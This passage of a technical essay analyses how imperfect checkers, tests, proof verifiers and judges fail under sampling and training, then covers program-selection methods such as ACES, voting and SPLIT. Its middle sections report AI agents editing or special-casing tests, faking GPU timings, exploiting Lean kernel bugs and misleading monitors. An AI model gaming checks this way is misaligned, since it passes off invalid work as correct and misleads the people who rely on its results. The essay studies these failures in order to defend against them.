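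Software with a proof of correctness can have the same gap. In an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me, Kiran Gopinathan described two bugs found by feeding malformed files to a compression program verified in Lean. One was in the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The other was in the program's archive reader, which relied on a size stated in the file without checking it. The proofs didn't cover that code, so neither bug contradicted them.

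### The limit on selection alone

Let q be the probability that a single sample is an exploit that the checker accepts. A selection rule can return an exploit only if the pool contains one, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For a pool of N samples,

P(an exploit is returned) ≤ P(the pool contains an exploit) ≤ q + q + … + q = Nq

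For independent samples, the middle term follows the coverage formula with q in place of p, and is about Nq when Nq is small. If q is one in a million, a pool of 100 samples returns an exploit at most 0.01% of the time, and a pool of 10,000 at most 1% of the time.

Exploits lower the precision ceiling as any false positives do, so the bound is less reassuring when correct answers are even rarer than exploits. In the table, the pool has 10,000 candidates and q is still one in a million. The checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one except the exploits, and the system picks at random among the candidates that pass.

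| Chance that a sample is correct | Returns a correct answer | Returns an exploit | Share of returned answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99% |
| Never | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |

The 1% bound holds in every row, but it is a share of all problems, including those for which the system returns nothing. Most of the accepted answers to very hard problems are exploits.

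Rare exploits are also more likely to appear on large benchmarks, where there are more attempts. Leang and colleagues' largest run on PutnamBench allowed about 1.4 million attempts. If q were one in a million, such a run would produce one or two exploits on average. The second half of those attempts solved only five more problems, so even one exploit could account for a fifth of that gain.

The risk is higher when the system ranks accepted candidates by a score that an exploit can inflate. For example, a system that returns the fastest passing program will pick one that fakes an extremely short running time, even if the pool contains dozens of correct programs.

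### How training raises q

Selection doesn't change the probability that the model produces an exploit, but training can increase it. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.01% per sample, and each round of training doubles its odds. Its probability rises to about 9% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. At most 1% of 100-sample pools would contain the exploit before training, but almost all would after ten rounds.

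Training can reward an exploit only after the model has sampled one. If each sample has a 0.01% chance of being an exploit and the model generates eight samples per problem, the first exploit appears after about 1,250 problems on average, and many training runs use far more than that. Training also rewards correct answers, but the rewards for an exploit can add up faster because the same exploit may work on thousands of problems, while a correct answer usually solves only one.

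*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change in a setting where a program could calculate the true quality of every output. A set of rules allowed or blocked requests based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program could work out exactly which features mattered.

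The researchers then trained the model with a flawed checker that tested whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Over 150 training steps, the average true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed checker's score ended at 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, in one example naming eight when only three mattered. Training with the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

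A checker's error rate did not predict whether the model would learn to exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, an error that affects both selection and training. The checker that ignored padding made this error 21% of the time. A checker with heavy random noise made it 31% of the time, but the noise mainly weakened learning and did not cause padding. The loss of true quality recurred in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, though its size varied. The experiments covered small models and one narrow task.

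Search with feedback can also raise q without changing the model's weights. In evolutionary search, a program gives the model its best earlier attempts to improve. If one of those attempts is an exploit, the model may copy or refine it, so later samples are more likely to contain it. The Nq bound then fails unless q is recalculated for each round.

### Code written to pass the tests

An agent that can read its tests can write code for those particular tests, and one with permission to edit them can change what counts as a pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the written task to measure how often agents do this. In the one-off version, they changed one expected result to a wrong value. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A correct program fails both versions, so any program that passes violates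 the specification.

They made both versions of 349 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They told agents to prioritize the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop if they found a faulty test. Agents could submit up to ten times and see which tests failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed about half of the conflicting software tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, changed its answer on repeated calls, or made unequal values count as equal. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

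These rates depended heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, changing it reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked for code that met the specification and passed every test. No code can do both on these tasks, so some failures under that prompt could reflect the contradictory request. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the tasks when the prompt asked only for code that met the specification and told them not to modify the tests.

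The rates also don't measure how often an agent cheats when an honest solution exists, because no sample can be correct on any task in the benchmark (the bottom row of the earlier table). Shetty and Jain (2025) raise this objection and report that leading models also exploited the evaluator on GSO, a set of realistic tasks in which agents try to make software faster. *EvilGenie* (2025) also observed explicit exploitation by the programming agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

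Agents may also find the answers outside the tests. NIST cites agents that found later versions of a codebase in its stored history, and others that looked up benchmark answers online. When evaluators at Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many of those benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### Evaluators that timed invalid programs

An evaluator of program speed has to check a program's output and time its run, and a fault in either step can make an invalid program look fast. In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its automated system had made GPU programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts couldn't confirm the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

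Sakana's researchers later measured how much such faults could affect a benchmark. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times over all the tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known faults. Some invalid programs had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than the reference. The drop in the average doesn't measure exploitation alone, because some excluded tasks had inefficient reference programs that a valid solution could also beat easily.

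While building a stricter benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran teams of agents on GPU programming problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) as attempts to game the evaluator. The most common method, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Another 3.3% altered the functions that measured time, 2.5% did their work where the timer didn't record it, and 1.6% stored the results from the correctness check and returned them during the timed runs.

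At an exploit rate of 14.5%, a pool of eight independent submissions would contain at least one exploit 71% of the time. The agents' submissions weren't independent, though, because later agents could start from earlier solutions. The rate is also uncertain because it comes from automated checks and a language model judge, which could miss exploits or reject legitimate programs.

### False proofs and misstated theorems

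A false proof can pass if the proof checker has a bug. Older versions of Lean had a bug in a command that searches for the next step of a proof, and Lean sometimes reported success although the step remained unproved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined another proof from the same family of models. It had the outline of an induction but lacked the main step, and it did not compile without the suspect command.

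Other false proofs exploit the program that calls Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists outputs that replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, stopped Lean before it reached the theorem, or added an unproved assumption. In these cases, Lean correctly checks what it receives, but the program counts the result as a proof of the original theorem.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because all Lean proofs depend on it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean accepted it because the kernel was missing a check. The developers submitted a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

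Lean's release notes of September 2026 describe three more flaws that could let someone prove a false statement. An OpenAI researcher, using the company's internal models, had reported all three. Each flaw required a deliberately constructed input, so none was likely to affect mathematicians checking their own work. The risk is greater for a system that accepts proofs from a capable model under strong pressure to pass.

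A proof can also be valid but establish the wrong theorem. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a formal version of Problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same benchmarks, and found 398 defects that a program could confirm. Half were unproved statements declared as axioms, which a prover can cite without proof. Many others made a theorem impossible to prove, which lowers scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with unprovable statements. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, by contrast, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates.

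### Hidden tests

If an agent can't see a test, it can't easily write code for that test alone. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero. It also lowered performance on the original tasks, because visible tests help agents find honest mistakes. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and kept agents from editing them, but agents could still write code for particular tests.

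Hidden tests can also catch programs that depend on particular inputs. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reran each new best GPU program on data sizes and extreme values outside the benchmark's own tests. Of the programs checked this way, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each candidate inside the software that would use it in practice and measures the whole system's response time and accuracy.

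If a fraction h of exploits would also pass the hidden tests, adding those tests reduces q to hq. But repeated verdicts reveal information about the tests, so an agent that submits often enough can learn to pass them. A final set of tests that has never been used for feedback avoids this problem.

### Isolation

Isolation prevents a candidate from changing the checker or reading its answers. Lin and colleagues run each submission in a separate process, give it fresh inputs, and confirm that it hasn't altered the timing functions. *Kevin* fixed its memory problem by running the candidate before the reference program, so that memory held no correct results for the candidate to reuse.

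Isolation can block some attacks on a proof checker, but it can't stop a false proof that the checker's kernel accepts through a fault of its own. Lean's release notes from July 2026 describe both cases. The notes of 22 July describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false proof, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. That bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. The notes of 28 July report that the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" worked even with comparator.

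### A second proof checker

A second, independently written proof checker helps because a false proof must then pass both. If their faults are unrelated, an exploit for one will rarely work on the other. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, four official versions of the kernel accepted a false proof, but checkers that worked out the relevant rule independently rejected it.

A second checker would have stopped exploits of two of the three September bugs. Nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, rejected two false proofs that used one of the bugs, and it doesn't use the software that contained another. But it accepted a false proof that used the remaining bug.

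The Collatz "disproof" got past both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda by combining two unrelated bugs. The nanoda bug already had a fix, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A generator that receives both checkers' verdicts can search for such combinations, so multiplying the two false-positive rates would understate the risk that both accept a false proof.

### Reviewing the formal statement

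Proof checkers, however many are used, cannot detect that a formal theorem misstates the original problem, so someone has to compare the two. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that readers of one large OpenAI release need to compare twelve formal statements instead of reading 249 pages of mathematics.

Language models can help find suspect statements but can't yet replace expert review. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real error. It was better at noticing missing conditions than at recognising subtle mistranslations.

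### Auditing a sample

A human audit can uncover exploits that nobody thought to test for. If 2% of accepted outputs are exploits, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, but if only 0.1% are, the chance is 10%. The auditor also has to recognise the exploit. For systems that return the highest-scoring output, it makes sense to check those outputs separately, as Lin and colleagues do before adopting any program as a new baseline.

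*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to screen records of agents' work, because many evaluations produce too much text for people to read. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, language model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on software issues. One agent persuaded a monitor by describing a violation of the task as support for older software.

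Monitors become less reliable if developers also use them in training. *Steering RL Training* found that penalising flagged outputs reduced exploitation more than removing them from the training data did, but some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. A random human audit doesn't train models to evade it if its results have no effect on the reward.

Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop can also reduce exploitation. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

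### Are exact checkers still safer than learned judges?

Defenders of exact checkers can reply that these cases are mostly repairable bugs, while a learned judge makes errors across the whole range of outputs it scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports this. It trained models on medical and science questions with language model judges as the reward. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of judges 76% to 82% of the time. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores tracked the panel's closely. The panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the points that the stronger judge newly credited.

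Lean's record is much better when the theorem is stated correctly. The known kernel exploits needed unusual, carefully constructed inputs, and fixing each bug blocked that exploit for every future proof. There is no comparable fix for a judge that sometimes scores confident explanations too highly. But AI helped expose all five of the bugs described in the release notes from July to September 2026, so a strong generator may find the next bug before the developers do.

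The reply is weaker for test suites and speed evaluators, because they have to run the candidate's code, which can then interfere with the check, and they test only some of the possible inputs. The high rates on ImpossibleBench and SOL-ExecBench came from checkers of this kind. Arunkumar and colleagues found a case where the learned judge was safer. Their model exploited a fixed rule that ignored padding, but training with a language model judge did no measurable harm, because that judge still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

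## How should one choose when several candidates pass, none pass, or checks are costly?

If several candidates pass an exact checker, any of them will do. If they pass an imperfect one, evidence the checker didn't use can help break the tie, such as whether candidate programs agree on new inputs. When nothing passes, repairing a failed candidate can work much better than sampling more, but only if the feedback is reliable. When checks take a lot of time or compute, a small trial on labelled problems is a safer way to decide how to allocate them than a fixed rule.

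### Random choice and likelihood

Choosing at random among the candidates that passed gives their average accuracy and avoids accidental bias. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which studies votes among language models, points out that breaking ties in a fixed order, such as alphabetically, can raise or lower a score depending on which answers the order happens to favour. *DOCE* (2024), a study of program selection, breaks ties by choosing the candidate with the lowest index. This amounts to a random choice when the samples are independent, but beam search usually lists its most probable candidate first, so the same rule would then select by likelihood.

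Likelihood can be a good way to choose among the candidates that pass, even where it is a bad way to rank all of them. Suppose a model writes ten programs. Five share a mistake and have an average log-probability of −0.10 per token, three are correct at −0.20, and two are oddly written and wrong at −0.60. Choosing by likelihood alone gives a program with the shared mistake. If tests reject those five programs but miss the fault in the two odd ones, five programs pass. A random choice among them is correct 60% of the time, while choosing the most probable one gives a correct program.

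The result depends on which errors the tests miss. If they catch the unusual errors but miss the common one, choosing by likelihood always gives a wrong program, while choosing at random gives a correct one three times in eight.

Several systems combine the model's probabilities with an outside signal. *Learning Deep Semantics for Test Completion* (2023) reranks the ten most probable next statements for a unit test by whether they compile and run. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) estimates the chance that a program is correct from its test results, the number of other programs that behave the same way, and its length-normalised log-probability. A user can then reject a program whose estimate is too low. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that adds likelihood to a measure of how similar the candidates are to each other.

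Most of the gain from reranking probably comes from the external verifier rather than the model's likelihood. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022), ranking a small model's programs by probability alone did slightly worse than not ranking them. In translation, Vassertail and Levy's blend of likelihood and a trained reranker beat the reranker alone by only 0.18 BLEU.

### Agreement among program outputs

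Correct programs for the same task should give the same outputs, while wrong ones can fail in many ways. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses this to break ties among the programs that pass the most tests. A language model writes random inputs without expected outputs. The system then runs each tied program on them and favours the largest group with matching outputs. If two programs differ on a tenth of all inputs, the chance that they agree on all 50 independently drawn inputs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

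The test inputs must be valid, because correct programs can behave differently on inputs that the task rules out. For problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) had a model write several validators and kept an input if at least 75% of them accepted it. The system dropped any group of programs that returned an empty output, for example after a crash. *CoSPlay* instead treats a crash as missing evidence, which penalizes a program less for failing on one unusual input.

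Other methods accept partial agreement. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) groups programs by how similar their behaviour is. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) adds up each program's similarity to all the others. It breaks ties by the number of counterexamples an analysis tool finds, and breaks any remaining ties at random.

Agreement is misleading when many programs share a mistake. If the tests in the earlier example missed the common mistake, the five programs that made it would outvote the three correct ones.

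### Further tests

When several candidates remain, a new test can help separate them. *BACE* (2026) takes two programs that have behaved identically so far, shows a language model the tests that both pass, and asks it for inputs on which they might differ. If the outputs differ, at most one is right, but this alone isn't enough to tell which. *BACE* keeps both outputs as rival tests and weighs them against the other evidence.

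A system can ask the user to help choose among the candidates. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes TiCoder, which finds the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether its expected output is right. If the splits are even, each answer removes half the candidates, so four answers could reduce sixteen candidates to one. But if every candidate makes the same wrong assumption, no test of that assumption separates them, and the user is never asked about it. TiCoder's evaluation used the benchmark's hidden solution in place of a person, so every question had a definite answer.

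### When the model writes its own tests

Many tasks come without trusted tests, so the model has to write both the programs and the tests, and either can be wrong. Even a varied set of tests can miss a bug. In an example from *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), a program had to copy one list into another but made both names refer to the same list. It passed all 16 model-written tests but failed 4 of 8 trusted ones. The bug appears only when a test copies a list, changes one copy and then reads the other, and none of the 16 did all three.

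The simplest way to use such tests is to count how many each program passes. CodeT, an older method, also groups programs with identical test results and favours large groups that pass many tests.

Ranking programs by the individual tests they pass usually works better than counting only the complete suites they pass, because a single faulty test makes a correct program fail the whole suite. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026), models wrote ten programs and ten test suites per problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on quantum programming problems, a random program was right 42.0% of the time. Choosing the program that passed the most complete suites raised this to 48.5%, and choosing the one that passed the largest share of individual tests raised it to 54.1%.

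### ACES: weighting tests by how well they separate programs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, argue that a test's value for ranking depends on whether it separates right programs from wrong ones. If a correct program passes the test with probability α and a wrong one with probability β, its usefulness is

δ = α − β

A correct test that every program passes has δ = 0, so it can't help. A faulty test can have a positive δ if the task allows more than one output for the tested input. Suppose the task doesn't define the result for an empty list, but the test's expected output is 0. If 67% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones return 0, then δ is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 and the test is useful. If the task allows only one output, a test that expects a different one fails every correct program, so δ can't be positive.

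Calculating δ directly requires knowing which programs are correct, so Sun and colleagues judge each test by the others. They set one test aside and rank the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass. The leave-one-out AUC is the chance that a program that passes the held-out test ranks above one that fails it, counting a tie as half. If it is above 0.5, programs that pass the held-out test tend to pass more of the other tests than programs that fail it. If it is below 0.5, they tend to pass fewer.

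In one of their constructed examples, three correct programs pass 6, 5 and 4 of ten tests, and five wrong ones pass 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Ranking by the number of tests passed ties one correct program with three wrong ones. One test accepts only the three correct programs. Without it, their counts fall to 5, 4 and 3, and the wrong programs' counts don't change. If we pair each correct program with each wrong one, the correct program is ahead in 8 of the 15 pairs and tied in 4. Counting each tie as half, the test's AUC is (8 + 2)/15, or 0.67. Another test accepts only the five wrong programs, and its AUC is 0.

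The simpler version of the method, ACES-C, gives each test the weight

w = max(0, AUC − ½) × p(1 − p)

where p is the share of programs that pass it. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average,

(AUC − ½) × p(1 − p) = π(1 − π) × (A − ½) × δ

Here π is the share of correct programs, and A is the chance that the other tests rank a correct program above a wrong one. Since π is fixed and A hardly changes from test to test, the weight is roughly proportional to δ for useful tests and zero for misleading ones. In the example, the weighted scores put all three correct programs above all five wrong ones.

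The proof needs A to be above ½, so the tests must be helpful on average. It also assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent once we know whether the program is correct. That is doubtful, because programs with the same bug tend to fail the same tests. If most of the tests are based on the same misunderstanding of the task, the method will favour programs based on it too. A second version, ACES-O, recalculates the weights as the ranking improves, which can raise the weight of useful tests that the first ranking undervalued.

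The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| Counting passed tests | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| ACES-C | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
| ACES-O | 84.15 | 74.39 | 72.37 |

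ACES has a smaller lead over the best earlier methods than Sun and colleagues' comparison suggests. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that scores programs, tests and written specifications by how well they agree with each other. Sun and colleagues compare ACES with the most basic variant of this method, which scored 74.17% on HumanEval. A fuller variant, which also favours programs that behave like many others, scored 83.38% on HumanEval and 73.54% on HumanEval+, about a point below ACES-O.

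Sun and colleagues also tested somewhat newer models on LeetCode problems, which are much harder for them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 14.64 | 20.54 | 20.68 |
| Counting passed tests | 14.04 | 23.25 | 17.11 |
| ACES-C | 17.54 | 28.07 | 25.00 |
| ACES-O | 15.35 | 21.49 | 19.74 |

For two of the three models, choosing the candidate that passed the most tests did worse than taking one sample, so badly written tests can be worse than none. ACES-C beat both methods for all three models. ACES-O, which did best on the easier problems, was unreliable here.

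Weighting cannot make up for a very bad set of tests. On the 14 MBPP problems with the most misleading tests, none of the three ways of using the tests solved more than one problem. Evidence from outside the tests can help. Adding a method that inspects the programs' code and outputs raised ACES-C from 71.34% to 77.44% on HumanEval+ and from 71.19% to 76.11% on MBPP. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, suggests evaluating a test generator both on its tests and on how well they help select programs, since correct but weak tests may add little.

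### Majority voting

Majority voting can be used without a checker if the final answers are short enough to compare. It picks the right answer when that answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most samples are wrong. If the right answer appears in 30% of samples and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large vote will pick the right one. But if one wrong answer appears in 40%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

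Voting stalls because it solves only the problems where the right answer is the most common one. Iyengar reports that voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves about 43% of the MATH competition problems, even though at least one sample is correct on up to 98% of them. Voting still improves on the model's average solve rate of 27%.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists three ways to handle a tied vote: reporting that there is no consensus, asking for more votes, or picking one of the leading answers at random.

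A model can choose better from a pool of candidates by reading them than by only counting how often each answer appears. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had models check their own answers and found that comparing candidates helps to locate errors. Larger pools also made the checking more accurate. Without such help, the leading models of the time were remarkably weak at checking.

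### When nothing passes

When no candidate passes, the system can abstain, draw more candidates or repair one that failed. Abstaining is best when another attempt probably isn't worth the resources it would use, and each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half of all problems and no chance on the rest. The first attempt succeeds 5% of the time. After 20 failures, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the next attempt has a 1.1% chance of success. At that point, the system should stop if a correct answer is worth less than about 90 attempts.

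Repair changes the chance of success because the model receives information about why it failed. Menet and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-Instruct ten rounds in which it received a summary of the test results and tried again. The table compares the results with the coverage of ten independent attempts. The last column is approximate because it comes from the reported gap between using trusted tests and using tests the model wrote itself.

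| Benchmark | Any of 10 independent attempts correct | Repair with trusted tests | Repair with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 46.4% | 63.8% | about 33% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 67.8% | 72.3% | about 56% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 28.6% | 72.1% | about 72% |

With trusted tests, repair beat even a perfect choice from the independent pool on all three benchmarks. The same tests guided the repairs and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from programs fitted to those tests.

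The model's own tests worked as well as trusted ones on the LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, but gave no benefit on BigCodeBenchHard, which has no such examples. Menet and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, since running code can show a model how a library behaves but not what the user meant. When they added descriptions of the tests, with examples, to the quantum programming problems, the gain from repair rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, repaired well with trusted tests but hardly improved with their own, so a model's skill at writing tests also matters.

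A system can sometimes detect the ambiguity and ask the user for clarification. If its latest attempts still behave differently, the description is probably ambiguous. An estimate based on this disagreement put the loss from ambiguity at 27.1 points on BigCodeBenchHard, where the measured gap was 30.7, and 11.7 points on the quantum problems, where it was 16.1.

A repaired candidate should compete with the original instead of replacing it automatically. Tomihari and Ichikawa keep the original winner in the pool and discard repairs that duplicate earlier candidates or fail the public tests. On LiveCodeBench, their system solved 18 of the 117 problems for which all five of Gemma 4's original programs were wrong, and 7 of 215 for Qwen3-32B. But it also returned wrong programs for some problems that the original pools had covered with at least one correct program (18 for Gemma and 8 for Qwen).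 These selection errors offset the gains from repair, so final accuracy only matched the original coverage for Gemma and fell one problem short of it for Qwen.

### What an extra check buys

Checking time grows with the number of candidates, while each extra candidate usually helps less. In Welleck and colleagues' timings for 3,000 sums of powers of x, going from one candidate per problem to ten added about 23 minutes of checking. Judging by their failure rates, this solved about 170 more problems, or one for every 8 seconds of added checking. Going from ten to fifty added an hour and three quarters and solved about 190 more, or one every 34 seconds. These times per solved problem are probably too low, because timeouts counted as correct answers, and they exclude the time spent generating the candidates.

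Their worst-case figure allows one second per check. A time limit like this makes the maximum bill predictable.

The order of the checks also affects how long they take. With an exact checker, the system can stop at the first candidate that passes, so testing the most probable candidates first can save time without letting a wrong answer through, even if likelihood predicts correctness poorly. Fast checks should usually come before slow ones. If compiling a program takes one second and rejects half the candidates, and the full tests take a minute, compiling first cuts the time for 100 candidates from 100 minutes to about 52.

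### Dividing a budget with SPLIT

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, divides a fixed budget among samples, models, and checks. It uses a trial on labelled problems, typically with 32 samples each, to estimate how much the problems vary in difficulty, which models fail on the same problems, and how often the checker is wrong. It then puts these estimates into the success formula for imperfect checkers to predict the result of every allowed combination, and chooses the best one within the budget.

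The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the combination that proved best in hindsight, on problems outside the trial. The MATH results use a simulated checker, and the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, use real tests.

| Rule | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Use only the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 |
| Mix all models equally | 16.73 | 2.33 |
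| Use the most accurate model for its cost | 19.81 | 3.74 |

The 12-point loss for the strongest model is partly an artefact of the smallest budgets. These don't cover even one sample from Llama-3-70B, so the rule submits nothing. SPLIT instead draws three samples from the 8-billion-parameter version and solves 36% of the problems. A sensible user would also switch to a smaller model. On CodeContests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest model could be due to chance.

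The reason to use SPLIT is that, unlike any of the simple rules, it did well in every test. When the checker was a language model judge and each call used as much of the budget as a sample, making one call per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.58 points on GPQA. Making nine calls lost 1.69 points on MATH-500 and 3.84 on GPQA, while SPLIT lost 0.06 and 0.02. A rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues, which increases the number of samples faster than the number of checks, was very slightly better than SPLIT on MATH-500 but lost 1.20 points on GPQA and about 12 on MATH.

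SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error affected all the options equally, so their order didn't change. The trial still has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar used a few older software agents to predict the results of newer ones, every method's forecasts were far too low. SPLIT also doesn't account for near-duplicate candidates, so it could overrate large pools.

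Sampling can also stop once a candidate passes, since more samples can't improve a random choice among the accepted ones. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted candidate matched the original plan's success rate while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

### When repeated judging lowers precision

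Asking a judge again seems a safe way to spend spare budget, but a majority vote among judges amplifies whatever most of them believe. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one call accepts a right and a wrong answer, and Tₖ and Fₖ the chances that a majority of k calls does. Iyengar proves that k calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to a judge can let more wrong answers through. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers with probability 75% each, and the other 40% with probability 5% each. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because it passes every answer the judge accepts more than half the time. Suppose also that the judge accepts the same 90% of right answers on every call and always rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change how many pass. If 40%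 of candidates are correct, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%.

The real judges came close to this pattern on MATH-500. Compared with a single call, a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, both in relative terms. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although the average ceiling barely moved. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.
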